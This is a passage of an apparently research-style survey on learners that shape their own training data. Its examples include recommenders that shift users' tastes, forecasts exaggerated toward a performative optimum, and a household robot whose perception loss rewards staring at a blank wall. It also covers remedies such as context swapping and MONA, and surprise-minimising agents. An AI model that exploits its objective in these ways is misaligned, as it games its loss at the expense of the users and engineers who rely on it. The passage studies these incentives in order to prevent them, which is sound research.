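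Q-learning could fail even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated, although it too was supposed to care only about the current reward. Its estimates did not separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which it usually took that action. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent in a state of cooperation and give it one artificial memory of defecting with a bad outcome. Without such an initialization, the agent always learned to defect.

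A learner passes these tests if it ignores future gains, but a robot needs more than that. In the supervised test, the learner accepts worse performance now to get easier data later. A robot that can turn its head may see the wall in the next frame, so even a policy optimized only for that frame can gain by looking away from the kitchen.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop next ranks them. In the supervised test, a learner that turns off the noise would leave the quiet environment to the next learner to arrive. This helps a competitor, since population-based training ranks learners against each other.

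In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a small population with a short interval (10 learners and T = 1), where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time.

It did not work in a simulation of a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, one user arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the user will click and shows that article at the top. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and users in general become more interested in the topics they are shown. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing its users' tastes as well as who visits.

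Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with 20 learners and an interval of 10. They switched off the random changes to settings, so the outer loop only copied the most accurate learners, as an engineer does when keeping the best checkpoint. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but the user base and the users' interests also shifted faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more shift than equally accurate ones without it, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Below 60% they caused less, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

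Context swapping had no significant effect on the amount of shift in this simulation, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverge. Once one copy has mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, the best recommendations differ between them, and a learner that moves constantly can't adapt to either.

Homes differ from the start, so a company that rotated its perception models and policies between customers' robots would face the same difficulty. A more basic problem is that context swapping only removes the benefit of changes that a learner leaves behind in its environment, such as a closed door. A policy of driving to the nearest wall moves with the learner, which can find a new wall in each flat if it stays there for an hour.

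*MONA* (2025) describes a later remedy for agents that exploit their reward over several steps. It trains the agent to optimise one step at a time and adds a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later. The agent's foresight comes from the overseer's judgment, so training gives it no incentive to learn a long strategy that the overseer does not understand. For the household robot, an overseer might approve of driving to the kitchen because the model needs frames from there. The method does not prevent exploits within a single step, which *MONA* describes as easier to address. Turning the camera to a wall is such an exploit, so the overseer's approval of more useful actions would have to outweigh the immediate fall in loss.

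*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the researchers behind the unit tests, suggests applying them to language models. The post reports no results, but it explains that the tests evaluate learning algorithms, not finished models, and this also applies to robots. A test of the household robot has to include the engineers' choice between checkpoints, because testing the perception network alone would miss an incentive introduced by that choice.

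### Where repeated retraining ends up

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose predictions change the data they are predicting. Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic developed the framework with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner in a 2020 paper of the same name. The *performative risk* of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using the model. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model only has to be the best model for the data it produces.

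Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster says heads has probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is then 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. (The original example also has a mirror-image case for tails.) With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining sets each new θ to 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the forecast and the true probability are both 75%, and the expected squared error is 0.1875.

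The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. There the forecast is 83% and the true probability is only 77%, yet the expected squared error is 0.1833, lower than an accurate forecast would give. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

The two points differ because retraining omits the term for the shift in the data. At the stable point, the derivative with the data held fixed is zero, so retraining stops. The omitted term is −2εθ = −0.1 there, so a higher θ would still lower the loss. A method that includes this term continues to the exaggerated forecast.

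This kind of exaggeration also occurs beyond coins and squared error. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts do not influence the outcome. When they do, the highest expected score generally goes to a report that differs from the forecaster's beliefs. A proof in the paper's supplement shows that this can happen even when the outcome responds only mildly to the forecast and there is exactly one accurate forecast.

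Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm called *performative gradient descent* that restores the missing term. It records how the data changed over the last few versions of the model, uses those changes to estimate how the data would change with the next version, and adds the result to the ordinary gradient. In one of their examples, the algorithm reaches the optimum, while repeated gradient descent can converge only to a parameter value twice as large, and full retraining alternates between the two ends of the allowed range.

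Much of this field treats reaching the optimum as progress. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) calls the optimum typically more desirable because it has the lowest possible risk. That makes sense for a bank that wants few errors on the customers it will actually have. For the household robot, though, the lowest possible risk on self-collected frames is at the wall. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts the available algorithms by whether they aim for stability or optimality. An engineer who used one from the optimality group to minimise loss on self-collected frames would be training the robot to choose easy views.

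The optimum is usually harder to find, which gives some accidental protection. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can check stability by examining a single model on its own data, whereas confirming an optimum requires comparing every possible model on the data each would produce. A robot that has never observed the hallway has no data showing that its loss would be lower there. But a search can do damage without finding the optimum, since any move towards easier views lowers the loss.

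Retraining may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least a fixed factor, which is five in the coin example. They also give a case that never converges. In a household version, the blinds close whenever the robot predicts a brightness of at least one half, and open otherwise. After a bright day the retrained model predicts 1, so the blinds close and the room is dark. The next model predicts 0, and the blinds open again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such abrupt responses are common in practice, because people often act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold.

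Even when a stable point exists, finding one can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues) shows that this becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game almost as soon as the data respond too strongly to the model for the convergence proof to apply. No known algorithm finds such an equilibrium quickly in every case. The convergence proof also does not cover the neural networks in a typical robot, because their losses lack the required curvature. An engineer therefore cannot assume that retraining will lead to a stable model.

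Stability also offers less protection once the policy learns from reward. *Performative reinforcement learning* studies policies that change the environment's dynamics or rewards. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier methods as repeated retraining, in which each round finds the best policy for fixed dynamics and rewards. Each round ignores how the new policy will change the rewards, but accounts for which states the policy will visit. If the household robot's reward is its negative loss and its model has trained only on frames of the wall, the best policy is to stay at the wall. Retraining the model on the resulting frames does not change that policy, so the parked robot is at a stable point.

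## Which observations are easy under which loss

The household robot parks at the wall because its model predicts or reconstructs pixels. Under a different perception loss, the same wall can be the hardest view in the flat, and the robot would have to go elsewhere to lower its loss.

### Rebuilding a frame and predicting the next one

A reconstruction model compresses a frame x into a short code E(x), and a decoder D rebuilds the frame from the code. The loss is the mean squared error over the p pixels:

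ℓ = (1/p) · ‖D(E(x)) − x‖².

In the simplest version, the code is a single number, the frame's average brightness, and the decoder gives every pixel that value. The loss equals the variance of the pixels. With black at 0 and white at 1, a wall whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a loss of 0.0004. A bookshelf with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a loss of 0.0625, about 156 times as high. A longer code lowers both losses, but the bookshelf needs a much longer code than the wall to reach the same loss.

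Dim light also lowers the squared error. If every pixel value and its reconstruction are halved, the error drops to a quarter. The robot could lower its loss by working at dusk, or by driving so close to a cupboard that the lens loses focus.

The loss of a next-frame predictor depends on how much the picture changes. For a small movement across a smooth image, copying the last frame gives an error of roughly

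ℓ ≈ v² · g²,

where v is the number of pixels by which the image shifts and g² is the mean squared brightness gradient along the shift. The error vanishes at a blank wall, where g is zero, and also for a still camera in a still room, where v is zero. A robot that can't stop can still halve its speed, which cuts the error to a quarter. A good world model predicts most of the shift from the movement command, but it still has to guess what will appear at the edge of the frame.

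Camera noise sets the lower limit on the loss. If each pixel has noise of variance σ², copying the previous frame of a still scene gives an expected squared error of 2σ² per pixel, because both frames are noisy. A model that has learned the noise-free scene reduces this error to σ².

### Depth from warping one frame onto another

Photometric depth learning trains a network to estimate the distance to every pixel in a single image, without a depth sensor. Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, trained two networks together on ordinary video. One estimates the depth of each pixel in a target frame, and the other estimates how the camera moved between that frame and a neighbouring one. From these two estimates, the program works out which pixel of the neighbouring frame shows the same point. It uses those pixels to assemble a copy Î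 of the target frame I, and the loss is the difference between the two:

ℓ = Σ |I(p) − Î(p)|, summed over the pixels p.

The simplest case is a camera that slides sideways by b metres. With a focal length of f pixels, a point at depth D shifts by f·b/D pixels. If f is 500 and b is 0.02, a bookshelf two metres away shifts by 5 pixels. If the network puts the shelf at four metres, the program compares each pixel with one 2.5 pixels from its true match, which often shows a different book. On a blank wall, both pixels are the same white, so the loss is zero whether the network puts the wall at two metres or forty.

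If the camera doesn't move, b is zero and every depth gives the same shift. If the camera only rotates, the shift doesn't depend on depth either. Fan, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper into Self-Supervised Monocular Indoor Depth Estimation*, note that indoor video, which usually comes from hand-held cameras, contains frequent rotations that act as noise in this kind of training.

A photometric depth model with a low loss at the wall may still get the wall's distance badly wrong, which is a problem for a robot driving towards it. A low loss for a reconstruction model at least means that the model can reproduce the wall.

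Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the wrong geometry can "cheat" on textureless scenes. They argue that the same model would fail on scenes with more varied layouts and appearance, so training on many videos forces it to learn real depth. This argument depends on the training data including varied scenes, and a robot that chooses its own views could leave them out.

### Removing and masking static frames

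Zhou and colleagues used KITTI, a collection of videos filmed from a car. Before training, they removed static scenes by dropping every sequence in which pixels moved by less than one pixel on average.

They also let a network give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, so that training could discount moving objects and hidden surfaces. Left alone, this network would set every weight to zero and have a perfect score. It is the selection effect inside a single frame, and ordinary gradient descent would find it, because the weights are outputs of the network and need no movement of the camera. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a penalty for low weights. For a pixel with error e and weight w, the total is

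w·e − λ · ln w,

which is smallest at w = λ/e, or at w = 1 if e is less than λ. With their λ of 0.2, a pixel with an error of 0.4 gets half weight.

Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, replaced the learned weights with a fixed rule. Their system, Monodepth2, keeps a pixel only if warping the neighbouring frame matches the target better than leaving that frame as it is:

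μ = 1 if error(I, warped frame) < error(I, unwarped frame), and 0 otherwise.

This *auto-mask* drops most pixels when the camera is still. It also drops blank surfaces and cars moving at the camera's own speed.

KITTI contains sequences in which the car was waiting at traffic lights, so Godard and colleagues could measure how much static frames hurt training. Their baseline's average depth error, as a fraction of the true depth, was 0.140 when they trained without the static frames and 0.146 with them. The full Monodepth2 system had errors of 0.115 and 0.116, so the static frames hardly affected it. When they replaced the auto-mask with their own version of the learned mask, the error was 0.123, slightly worse than the 0.120 they got with no mask.

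The mask protects the model's training, but it would make a poor scoring rule. Godard and colleagues multiply the error by μ and average over every pixel, so a masked pixel counts as zero. If an engineer used that average as the robot's score, a fully masked frame of the wall would get a perfect score, provided the depth map was flat enough to satisfy the smoothness term as well. Averaging over only the unmasked pixels would avoid this, and a fully masked frame would get no score.

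A household robot also can't ignore walls altogether. According to *StructDepth* (2021), white walls and ceilings make the photometric loss too weak to supervise depth indoors. Some indoor methods gave such regions no weight. *GAM-Depth* (2024) instead weights each pixel by its brightness gradient, so walls, floors and ceilings still contribute a little.

The auto-mask is still in use. *JEPADepth* (Grigore and Popa, 2026) adopts it unchanged, while *UM-Depth* (2025) uses a separate teacher network's depth estimates as the target for masked pixels. But many leading depth models no longer depend on the photometric loss. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that train on sensor measurements, synthetic scenes with exact depth, and labels from other models. One of them, Depth Anything, used 1.5 million labelled images and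 62 million unlabelled ones.

Labels do not always make the wall harder. Many of these models use an *affine-invariant* loss, because their training sets often give depth only up to an unknown scale and offset. Liu and colleagues write it as

ℓ = min over s and t of (1/n) Σ |s·yᵢ + t − yᵢ*|,

where yᵢ is the predicted depth of pixel i and yᵢ* the true depth. If the robot faces a flat wall squarely, every yᵢ* is the same. Setting s to zero and t to that depth gives a loss of zero for any prediction. A loss in metres would register the mistake.

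### Picking the matching view

A *contrastive loss* scores a model on whether it can match two views of the same thing. The program takes two crops of a frame, or two neighbouring frames, and hides one of them among N candidates. The encoder turns every view into a list of numbers, and the loss is

ℓ = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ],

where sⱼ is the similarity between the query and candidate j, s₊ is the similarity to the correct match, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them.

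If all N candidates come from the robot's own recent frames, the loss is highest when the robot is parked at the wall. Every candidate looks the same there, so the fraction is 1/N and the loss is ln N. For N = 256 that is 5.55 nats, the same as guessing at random, and more training won't lower it.

The robot does better if its frames differ from one another. If m of the 256 candidates are indistinguishable from the correct one and the encoder rules out the rest, the loss is ln m. Take the four places in the flat again, and suppose the encoder can tell the places apart but not two frames from the same place. The average loss is then approximately

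ln N − H(d),

where H(d) is the entropy of the robot's visits. Equal visits give about 4.2 nats and the wall-seeker's schedule gives about 5.3. When the model had only to forecast which place came next, its best loss was H(d) itself, so the two losses push the robot in opposite directions.

Whether a white wall is easy under a contrastive loss depends on where the other candidates come from. If the engineer draws them from a stored collection of street scenes and other people's kitchens, the wall stands out and the loss is small. For example, if the correct match leads every other candidate by 10 units of s/τ, the loss is ln(1 + 255·e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.01. The robot can then get a low loss by staying at the wall again, unless the collection contains other white walls.

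Even with its own frames as candidates, the robot has an easy option. It can tour places that look very different from one another, so that colour alone identifies the match, and avoid the row of similar kitchen cupboards that would require a finer distinction. (Some exploration methods reward a policy for raising the contrastive loss instead.)

### Confidence in the model's own labels

A robot without human labels can score its object detector by how sure the detector is:

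ℓ = −ln max q(y | x),

where q(y | x) is the probability that the detector gives to label y for an object in view x, and the maximum is over the labels. A top probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and one of 0.5 gives 0.69. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a coffee table that the detector calls a chair with 99% confidence also scores 0.01.

Detectors usually learn from web photographs, for which people chose the view. A robot minimising a detector's loss would look for similar views, such as a chair in good light, from the front, with nothing in the way. A blank wall has no objects to score, so the loss there depends on how the engineer treats an empty frame.

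*SEAL* (Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) rewards a simulated robot for confident detections. The robot builds a three-dimensional map from cubes 5 cm across, and each cube stores the detector's highest score so far for each type of object. The reward is the number of cubes with a score above 0.9 for at least one type. Walls aren't one of the object types, so they add nothing, and looking again at a chair whose cubes have already passed 0.9 doesn't raise the count.

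The map then supplies the training labels. If the detector recognises a couch from the front but misses it from the side, the program copies the confident label into the side view. After training on these labels, the detector's *AP50* in unseen simulated homes rose from 34.82 to 40.02. AP50 is the average precision when a predicted box must have an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box.

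The labels contributed more than the route. With the map's labels, random movements scored 35.43 and a policy that maximised the explored area scored 38.90. SEAL's own route scored only 35.35 with the detector's raw predictions as labels. Chaplot and colleagues admit that the method can't learn an object the detector never recognises from any angle, and that copying labels amplifies confident mistakes.

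An earlier method, from *Semantic Curiosity for Active Visual Learning* (Chaplot, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), rewarded the opposite. It used a flat map with one layer for each type of object. A cell in the "chair" layer changes from 0 to 1 the first time the detector reports a chair there, and the reward is the increase in the sum of all cells. If the detector calls a couch a couch from one side and a chair from the other, the robot earns the reward twice. After exploration, the simulator supplied the true labels for training.

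One of Chaplot and colleagues' comparison policies comes close to seeking easy views, because it maximised the number of objects detected. It found 382 in a test where random movement found 83, yet the detector trained on its frames scored 35.26, compared with 37.4 for random movement and 39.96 for semantic curiosity. Easy frames alone don't explain this result, because the random frames were slightly easier. The original detector scored 44.24 on them and 42.2 on this policy's frames. A lack of variety may explain it better, since Chaplot and colleagues point out that such a policy can keep looking at the same crowded scene.

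*Look Around and Learn* (Scarpellini, Rosa and colleagues, 2023) compared these policies under the same conditions. The paper's own policy also rewards disagreement. It averages the detector's probabilities for one object over all the views of it and uses the entropy of that average as the reward. Each policy collected 7,500 frames, and the researchers tested the retrained detectors on 4,000 images from other simulated homes. The original detector scored 40.33. The table gives the scores after retraining with four kinds of label.

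| Policy | True labels | Raw predictions | SEAL's map labels | Labels averaged over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look Around | 48.01 | 38.66 | 45.90 | 46.60 |
| Random goals | 47.20 | 39.67 | 41.19 | 41.88 |
| Nearest unexplored area | 45.06 | 40.18 | 41.98 | 43.09 |
| Semantic curiosity | 44.67 | 40.23 | 41.06 | 41.37 |
| SEAL | 44.57 | 39.33 | 43.01 | 42.38 |

Every detector got slightly worse when trained on raw predictions, including those from two policies that the table omits. With true labels, which rule out wrong pseudo-labels, SEAL's frames gave the lowest score of all seven policies. This fits the idea that detectors learn less from views they are confident about. But semantic curiosity, which rewards inconsistency, scored only 0.10 points higher, and random goals scored more than two points above both. Scarpellini and colleagues attribute the random policy's result to the variety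 of its frames.

This comparison has limits. Scarpellini and colleagues wrote their own versions of SEAL and semantic curiosity because no code was public. They report only one score for each combination. Their random policy sends the agent to random destinations, while the one in the SEAL experiments took random steps, so that agent probably saw much less of each home.

With the method running on a wheeled humanoid robot in real offices, the detector's score rose from 55.83 to 65.62, compared with 56.65 for random goals and 56.00 when a person chose the destinations. The test set had only 20 images, so these figures are rough.

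### Knowing where the robot is

A robot that tracks its own position usually keeps an estimate together with a variance. Driving increases the variance, because wheels slip, and seeing a landmark at a known position reduces it. Along one direction, if the variance is P and the sighting has an error variance of R, the new variance is

P′ = P·R / (P + R).

If the variance of the robot's position estimate has grown to 16 cm² on the way from the kitchen and it sights the coat rack with an error variance of 4 cm², the variance falls to 3.2 cm². Each further sighting lowers it again. A robot minimising this uncertainty would park beside a familiar, distinctive object. A blank wall is a bad choice because the robot can use it to measure its distance from the wall but not its position along the corridor.

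As with the detector, the score measures confidence rather than accuracy. The measured position does not appear in the formula, so if the robot mistakes another coat rack for the one on its map, the variance falls as much as it would for a correct match, while the estimate gets worse.

In *active SLAM* (simultaneous localisation and mapping), a robot chooses its route while it builds a map and tracks its position on it. A planner that only minimised P′ would keep the robot near landmarks already on the map, and the bedroom would never be mapped. Active Neural SLAM, a baseline in Chaplot and colleagues' semantic curiosity experiments, instead maximises the area explored. It covered 2.4 times as much area as random movement, and a detector trained on its frames scored 38.5, about 1.5 points below semantic curiosity.

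### An encoder that ignores its input

For a world model that predicts encodings, a typical loss is

ℓ = ‖P(E(s), m) − E(s′)‖².

*Representation collapse* occurs when an encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame. The predictor then only has to repeat those numbers, so this loss is zero on every frame. A robot that chooses trivial data changes which frames the loss is averaged over, but collapse lowers the loss on all frames and can therefore occur even on a fixed dataset.

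Splitting the improvement into learning and selection effects would not reveal collapse. A collapsed model scores better than its predecessor on last month's frames, so the improvement would count as learning. Held-out frames don't help if the engineer scores them with the same encoder. A better check is whether the encoding still contains enough information to recover something outside it, such as the pixels or the name of the room.

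Grigore and Popa guard against collapse in their depth system, which hides parts of an image and predicts their encodings from the visible parts. The targets come from a second encoder, whose parameters φ slowly follow the parameters θ of the first:

φ ← mφ + (1 − m)θ, with m a number between 0 and 1.

A stop-gradient keeps training from directly moving the targets towards the predictions. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a constant encoder would still predict the targets with zero loss. The system also trains on the photometric loss, which would be high for a constant encoding on ordinary street scenes.

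Other losses give a collapsed encoder a bad score. The contrastive loss is ln N when all encodings are equal. Scarpellini and colleagues use a *triplet loss*, which compares an object with another view of itself and with a different object:

ℓ = max(d₊ − d₋ + ε, 0).

Here d₊ and d₋ are the distances to the matching and non-matching encodings, and ε is a margin. If all the encodings are equal, both distances are zero and the loss is ε.

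The two problems can reinforce each other. If the robot films only the wall, an encoder with a constant output is nearly correct, and little in its training data would teach it to vary that output.

### Dividing by the variance

One repair is to measure the error relative to how much there was to get wrong:

ℓ = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the frame's average brightness. The crude model that paints every pixel the average shade now scores exactly 1 on the wall and on the bookshelf. If the wall's remaining variation is mostly camera noise, even a good model can't get far below 1 there, because a short code can't store the noise.

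The formula breaks down when a frame is perfectly uniform, since the denominator is zero. The usual remedy is a small constant in the denominator, but this can bring the wall's advantage back. The photometric losses above contain an example. Besides the plain pixel difference, Monodepth2 uses *SSIM*, an index of structural similarity in which 1 means identical. One of its factors compares two patches with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂:

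(2σ₁₂ + C) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C).

With pixel values from 0 to 1, C is 0.0009. For two uncorrelated patches of bookshelf, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, which correctly indicates a poor match. For two uncorrelated patches of wall, each with a standard deviation of 0.005, it is 0.0009/0.00095, or about 0.95.

Fan and colleagues identify these very high values, which distinguish wall patches poorly, as a reason depth networks train badly indoors. Their fix multiplies the pixel values by a number k greater than 1 but leaves the constants unchanged. With k = 5, the factor for the wall patches falls to about 0.42. Larger values of k separate wall patches better but also increase the loss in noisy regions where the network can't improve the match, such as surfaces hidden in one of the two frames.

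For next-frame prediction, the denominator has to be the change between frames, ‖s − s′‖², rather than the variance within a frame, because a still bookshelf has high variance and almost no prediction error. Dividing by the change compares the model with copying the last frame, much as the auto-mask compares warped and unwarped frames. On a still scene, a perfect model then scores about 0.5, since its error is σ² and the error from copying is 2σ². If the robot pans across a bookshelf that the model predicts well, the picture might change by 0.02 with a prediction error of 0.002, for a score of 0.1. The robot would then have an incentive to keep moving past things it has seen many times.

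Neither version removes the advantage of familiar views, because the denominator depends only on the frames and not on what the model has learned. Suppose the old kitchen and a new one both have a pixel variance of 0.05, and the model's reconstruction errors are 0.005 and 0.03. The normalised losses are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot stays in the old kitchen. Dividing by the model's own expected error instead would bring both losses close to 1, but they would stay near 1 even as the model improved.

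The table shows where each loss would lead a robot that minimised nothing else.

| Perception loss | Easy observations | Why | Is the blank wall easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | Blank, dim or blurred surfaces | Little detail to store | Yes |
| Next-frame prediction | Still scenes from a still camera | The last frame is already a good answer | Yes |
| Photometric depth | Textureless surfaces, or any scene without camera movement | Different depths give the same picture | Yes, at any predicted depth |
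| Contrastive, candidates from the robot's own frames | Places that look very different from one another | Few candidates resemble the match | No, the loss is near ln N |
| Contrastive, candidates from elsewhere | Views unlike the stored collection | The match stands out | Yes, unless the collection has similar walls |
| Confidence in own labels | Typical objects in good light | They resemble the detector's training photographs | Depends on how empty frames count |
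| Localisation uncertainty | Known landmarks | Each sighting lowers the variance | No |
| Prediction of encodings | Scenes whose changes the encoder leaves out | The encoding stays the same | Usually |
| Reconstruction divided by variance | Familiar, detailed views | The model has learned them | No, unless the added constant is too large |

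## Agents built to minimise their own surprise

A few researchers have deliberately built agents that act to lower their own prediction error. In *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, Der and Liebscher tried this on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. They wanted the robot to start with no reactions and develop behaviour from a goal of its own, without any task reward. The first goal they tested was to keep the robot's sensor readings predictable.

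### Holding the readings steady

In the general form of their method, a model predicts how the readings will change, and the error is

E = ‖x′ − x − M(x, y)‖².

Here x is the list of current readings, y the motor command, x′ the next readings and M the predicted change. Gradient descent on E adjusts both the model and the controller. But in the Khepera experiments, Der and Liebscher fixed M at zero, so the model always predicted that the readings would stay the same, and only the controller learned. The error was therefore the squared change in the readings, and any fall in it was purely a selection effect.

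The robot drove forward at a fixed speed, and a single artificial neuron set how fast it turned:

y = tanh(Σ cᵢxᵢ),

where cᵢ is the weight on sensor i. To learn the weights, the robot had to find out how turning affected its next readings. Der and Liebscher added a small, fast oscillation h to the neuron's input and changed each weight by

Δcᵢ = −ε · xᵢ · h · E,

with ε as the learning rate. If the error tends to be larger when the oscillation pushes the robot to the left, the weights shift so that it turns further to the right. The rule estimates from experience how actions change the incoming data, which is the term that ordinary model training leaves out.

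The robot started with no reactions and learned several behaviours within a few minutes. One was driving parallel to a wall, which keeps the infrared readings nearly constant. In one run it followed the inner wall of a circle of about 80 cm. After about 200 steps of 2 cm each, the experimenters moved it to the outer wall of a smaller circle, and it quickly adapted. A disturbance at around step 600 shifted it to a path closer to the wall, and it stayed on that path.

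The robot also learned to balance a table tennis ball. The experimenters held the ball in front of it as it moved, and after about 40 cm of driving the robot could keep the ball between its front sensors on its own, provided it drove fast enough to keep up. It learned this even with a damaged front sensor. A ball that stays in the same place relative to the sensors gives the same readings at every step, so this behaviour keeps the error low.

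The surroundings and the trainer influenced which behaviour appeared. For example, the trainer could encourage wall following by repeatedly starting the robot at a convenient angle to a wall. But every behaviour depended on the robot's fixed forward speed. A robot that can stop gets steady readings without learning anything, as Bliek's motionless camera did, and Der and Liebscher note that "do nothing" is a trivial solution to every goal of this kind that they considered. Forcing the robot to move removed the easiest way to lower the error and left those that took some skill. Forced movement might not be enough for a robot with a camera, which could lower its error by driving in circles in an empty hallway.

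### Running the prediction backwards

Der and Liebscher wanted the urge to move to come from the learning process as well. Their remedy was to reverse the direction of prediction. Once the next readings x′ have arrived, a backward model uses them to reconstruct the previous ones as x̂. The *time-loop error* is the squared difference between the real and reconstructed readings:

F = ‖x − x̂‖².

The name refers to the round trip, which goes one step forward through the world and one step back through the model.

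The linear case shows why this makes a robot move. Let x be the robot's speed, and let the speed at the next step be

x′ = c·x + ξ,

where c is a number that the controller can adjust and ξ is a random disturbance, such as wheel slip. If c is between 0 and 1, each step shrinks the speed, and the robot comes to rest apart from small jolts. A forward model that knows c predicts c·x, so its error is ξ² whatever the value of c. Lowering this error gives the controller no reason to leave rest.

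The backward model divides by c instead:

x̂ = x′/c = x + ξ/c.

The time-loop error is therefore

F = (x̂ − x)² = ξ²/c².

Its derivative with respect to c is −2ξ²/c³. If the learning rate ε absorbs the factor of 2, gradient descent changes c at each step by

Δc = ε·ξ²/c³,

which is positive whenever c is. Suppose c starts at 0.5, ε is 1 and ξ² is 0.01 at every step. The error is 0.04 at first, and after 23 steps c passes 1 and the error drops below 0.01. From then on any small speed grows instead of dying away, so rest is unstable. Random noise determines whether the robot sets off forwards or backwards.

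A robot's earlier speed is hard to reconstruct from its present speed if the robot always slows to a halt, and easier to reconstruct if small differences in speed grow over time.

In the linear case the speed would increase forever, but the real controller sets it to tanh(cx + H), which is bounded. With c at 1.5 and the bias H at zero, the robot would settle at about 86% of full speed in one direction or the other. But H also changes as the robot learns, so the Khepera reversed direction from time to time. When it hit an obstacle, the wheels slipped and ξ jumped. This sped up the learning and turned the robot round almost at once, so it did not get stuck in corners.

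Der and Liebscher then combined the two kinds of error on a Pioneer, another wheeled robot, with a camera. The time-loop error controlled its forward speed, and an ordinary prediction error controlled its turning towards a coloured ball. Over several minutes the robot began to move and react to the ball, and later it could follow the ball as it rolled freely, though less well than the Khepera. Der and Liebscher attribute this to longer delays from the control software and video hardware, which meant the robot could not make the small oscillations fast enough compared with the ball's movements. They had to use a cruder estimate of the effect of turning.

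In these experiments, the time-loop error covered only the wheels. It would stop the household robot from parking, but not from driving up and down the hallway between two blank walls.

### A reward for familiar states

Berseth and colleagues left their agents free to idle but put them in worlds where idling does not keep things predictable. In *SMiRL*, the agent maintains a probability model p of the states it has seen so far in the current episode. Its reward for reaching a state s is

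r = ln p(s),

after which it refits the model with s included. This is the log loss with its sign reversed, so the agent earns most in states that resemble those it has already seen.

If the model is a normal distribution for each pixel, a still view gives a higher reward than a busy one. The average reward per pixel is about −ln σ − 1.42, where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel's brightness over the episode. This is 2.49 for a still view where only camera noise varies (σ = 0.02) and −0.03 for a busy kitchen (σ = 0.25). A still bookshelf gives the same reward as a still wall, because the model compares each pixel with its own history.

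The policy receives the model's parameters as well as the current state, because an action affects both what the agent sees now and what will count as familiar later. This allows the policy to accept some surprise early on in exchange for less surprise later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter. The building site is unfamiliar at first, but the inside of the shelter stays the same in any weather.

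In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears complete rows. Clearing rows keeps the board close to how it looked before. After 3,000 rounds of training, the *SMiRL* agent played without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's real reward. In scenes from the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, kept its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it, and jumped forward on a moving treadmill. It fell less often in all three tasks.

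Agents trained with two methods that reward novelty did worse in Tetris and Doom the longer they trained. In Tetris, they built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them, and in the cliff task, the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

### Restless worlds and calm ones

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable each world is by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visit. The table gives the entropy for a novelty-seeking agent and a *SMiRL* agent, each minus the entropy for a random agent. The last column is the sum of these two differences, and a more negative sum indicates a less stable world.

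| Game | Novelty seeker | *SMiRL* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, the falling blocks create so much disorder that an agent looking for novelty adds little, while keeping order takes skill. In Berzerk, a random agent sees almost as little variety as one trained to avoid it, so an agent learns little by minimising surprise. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

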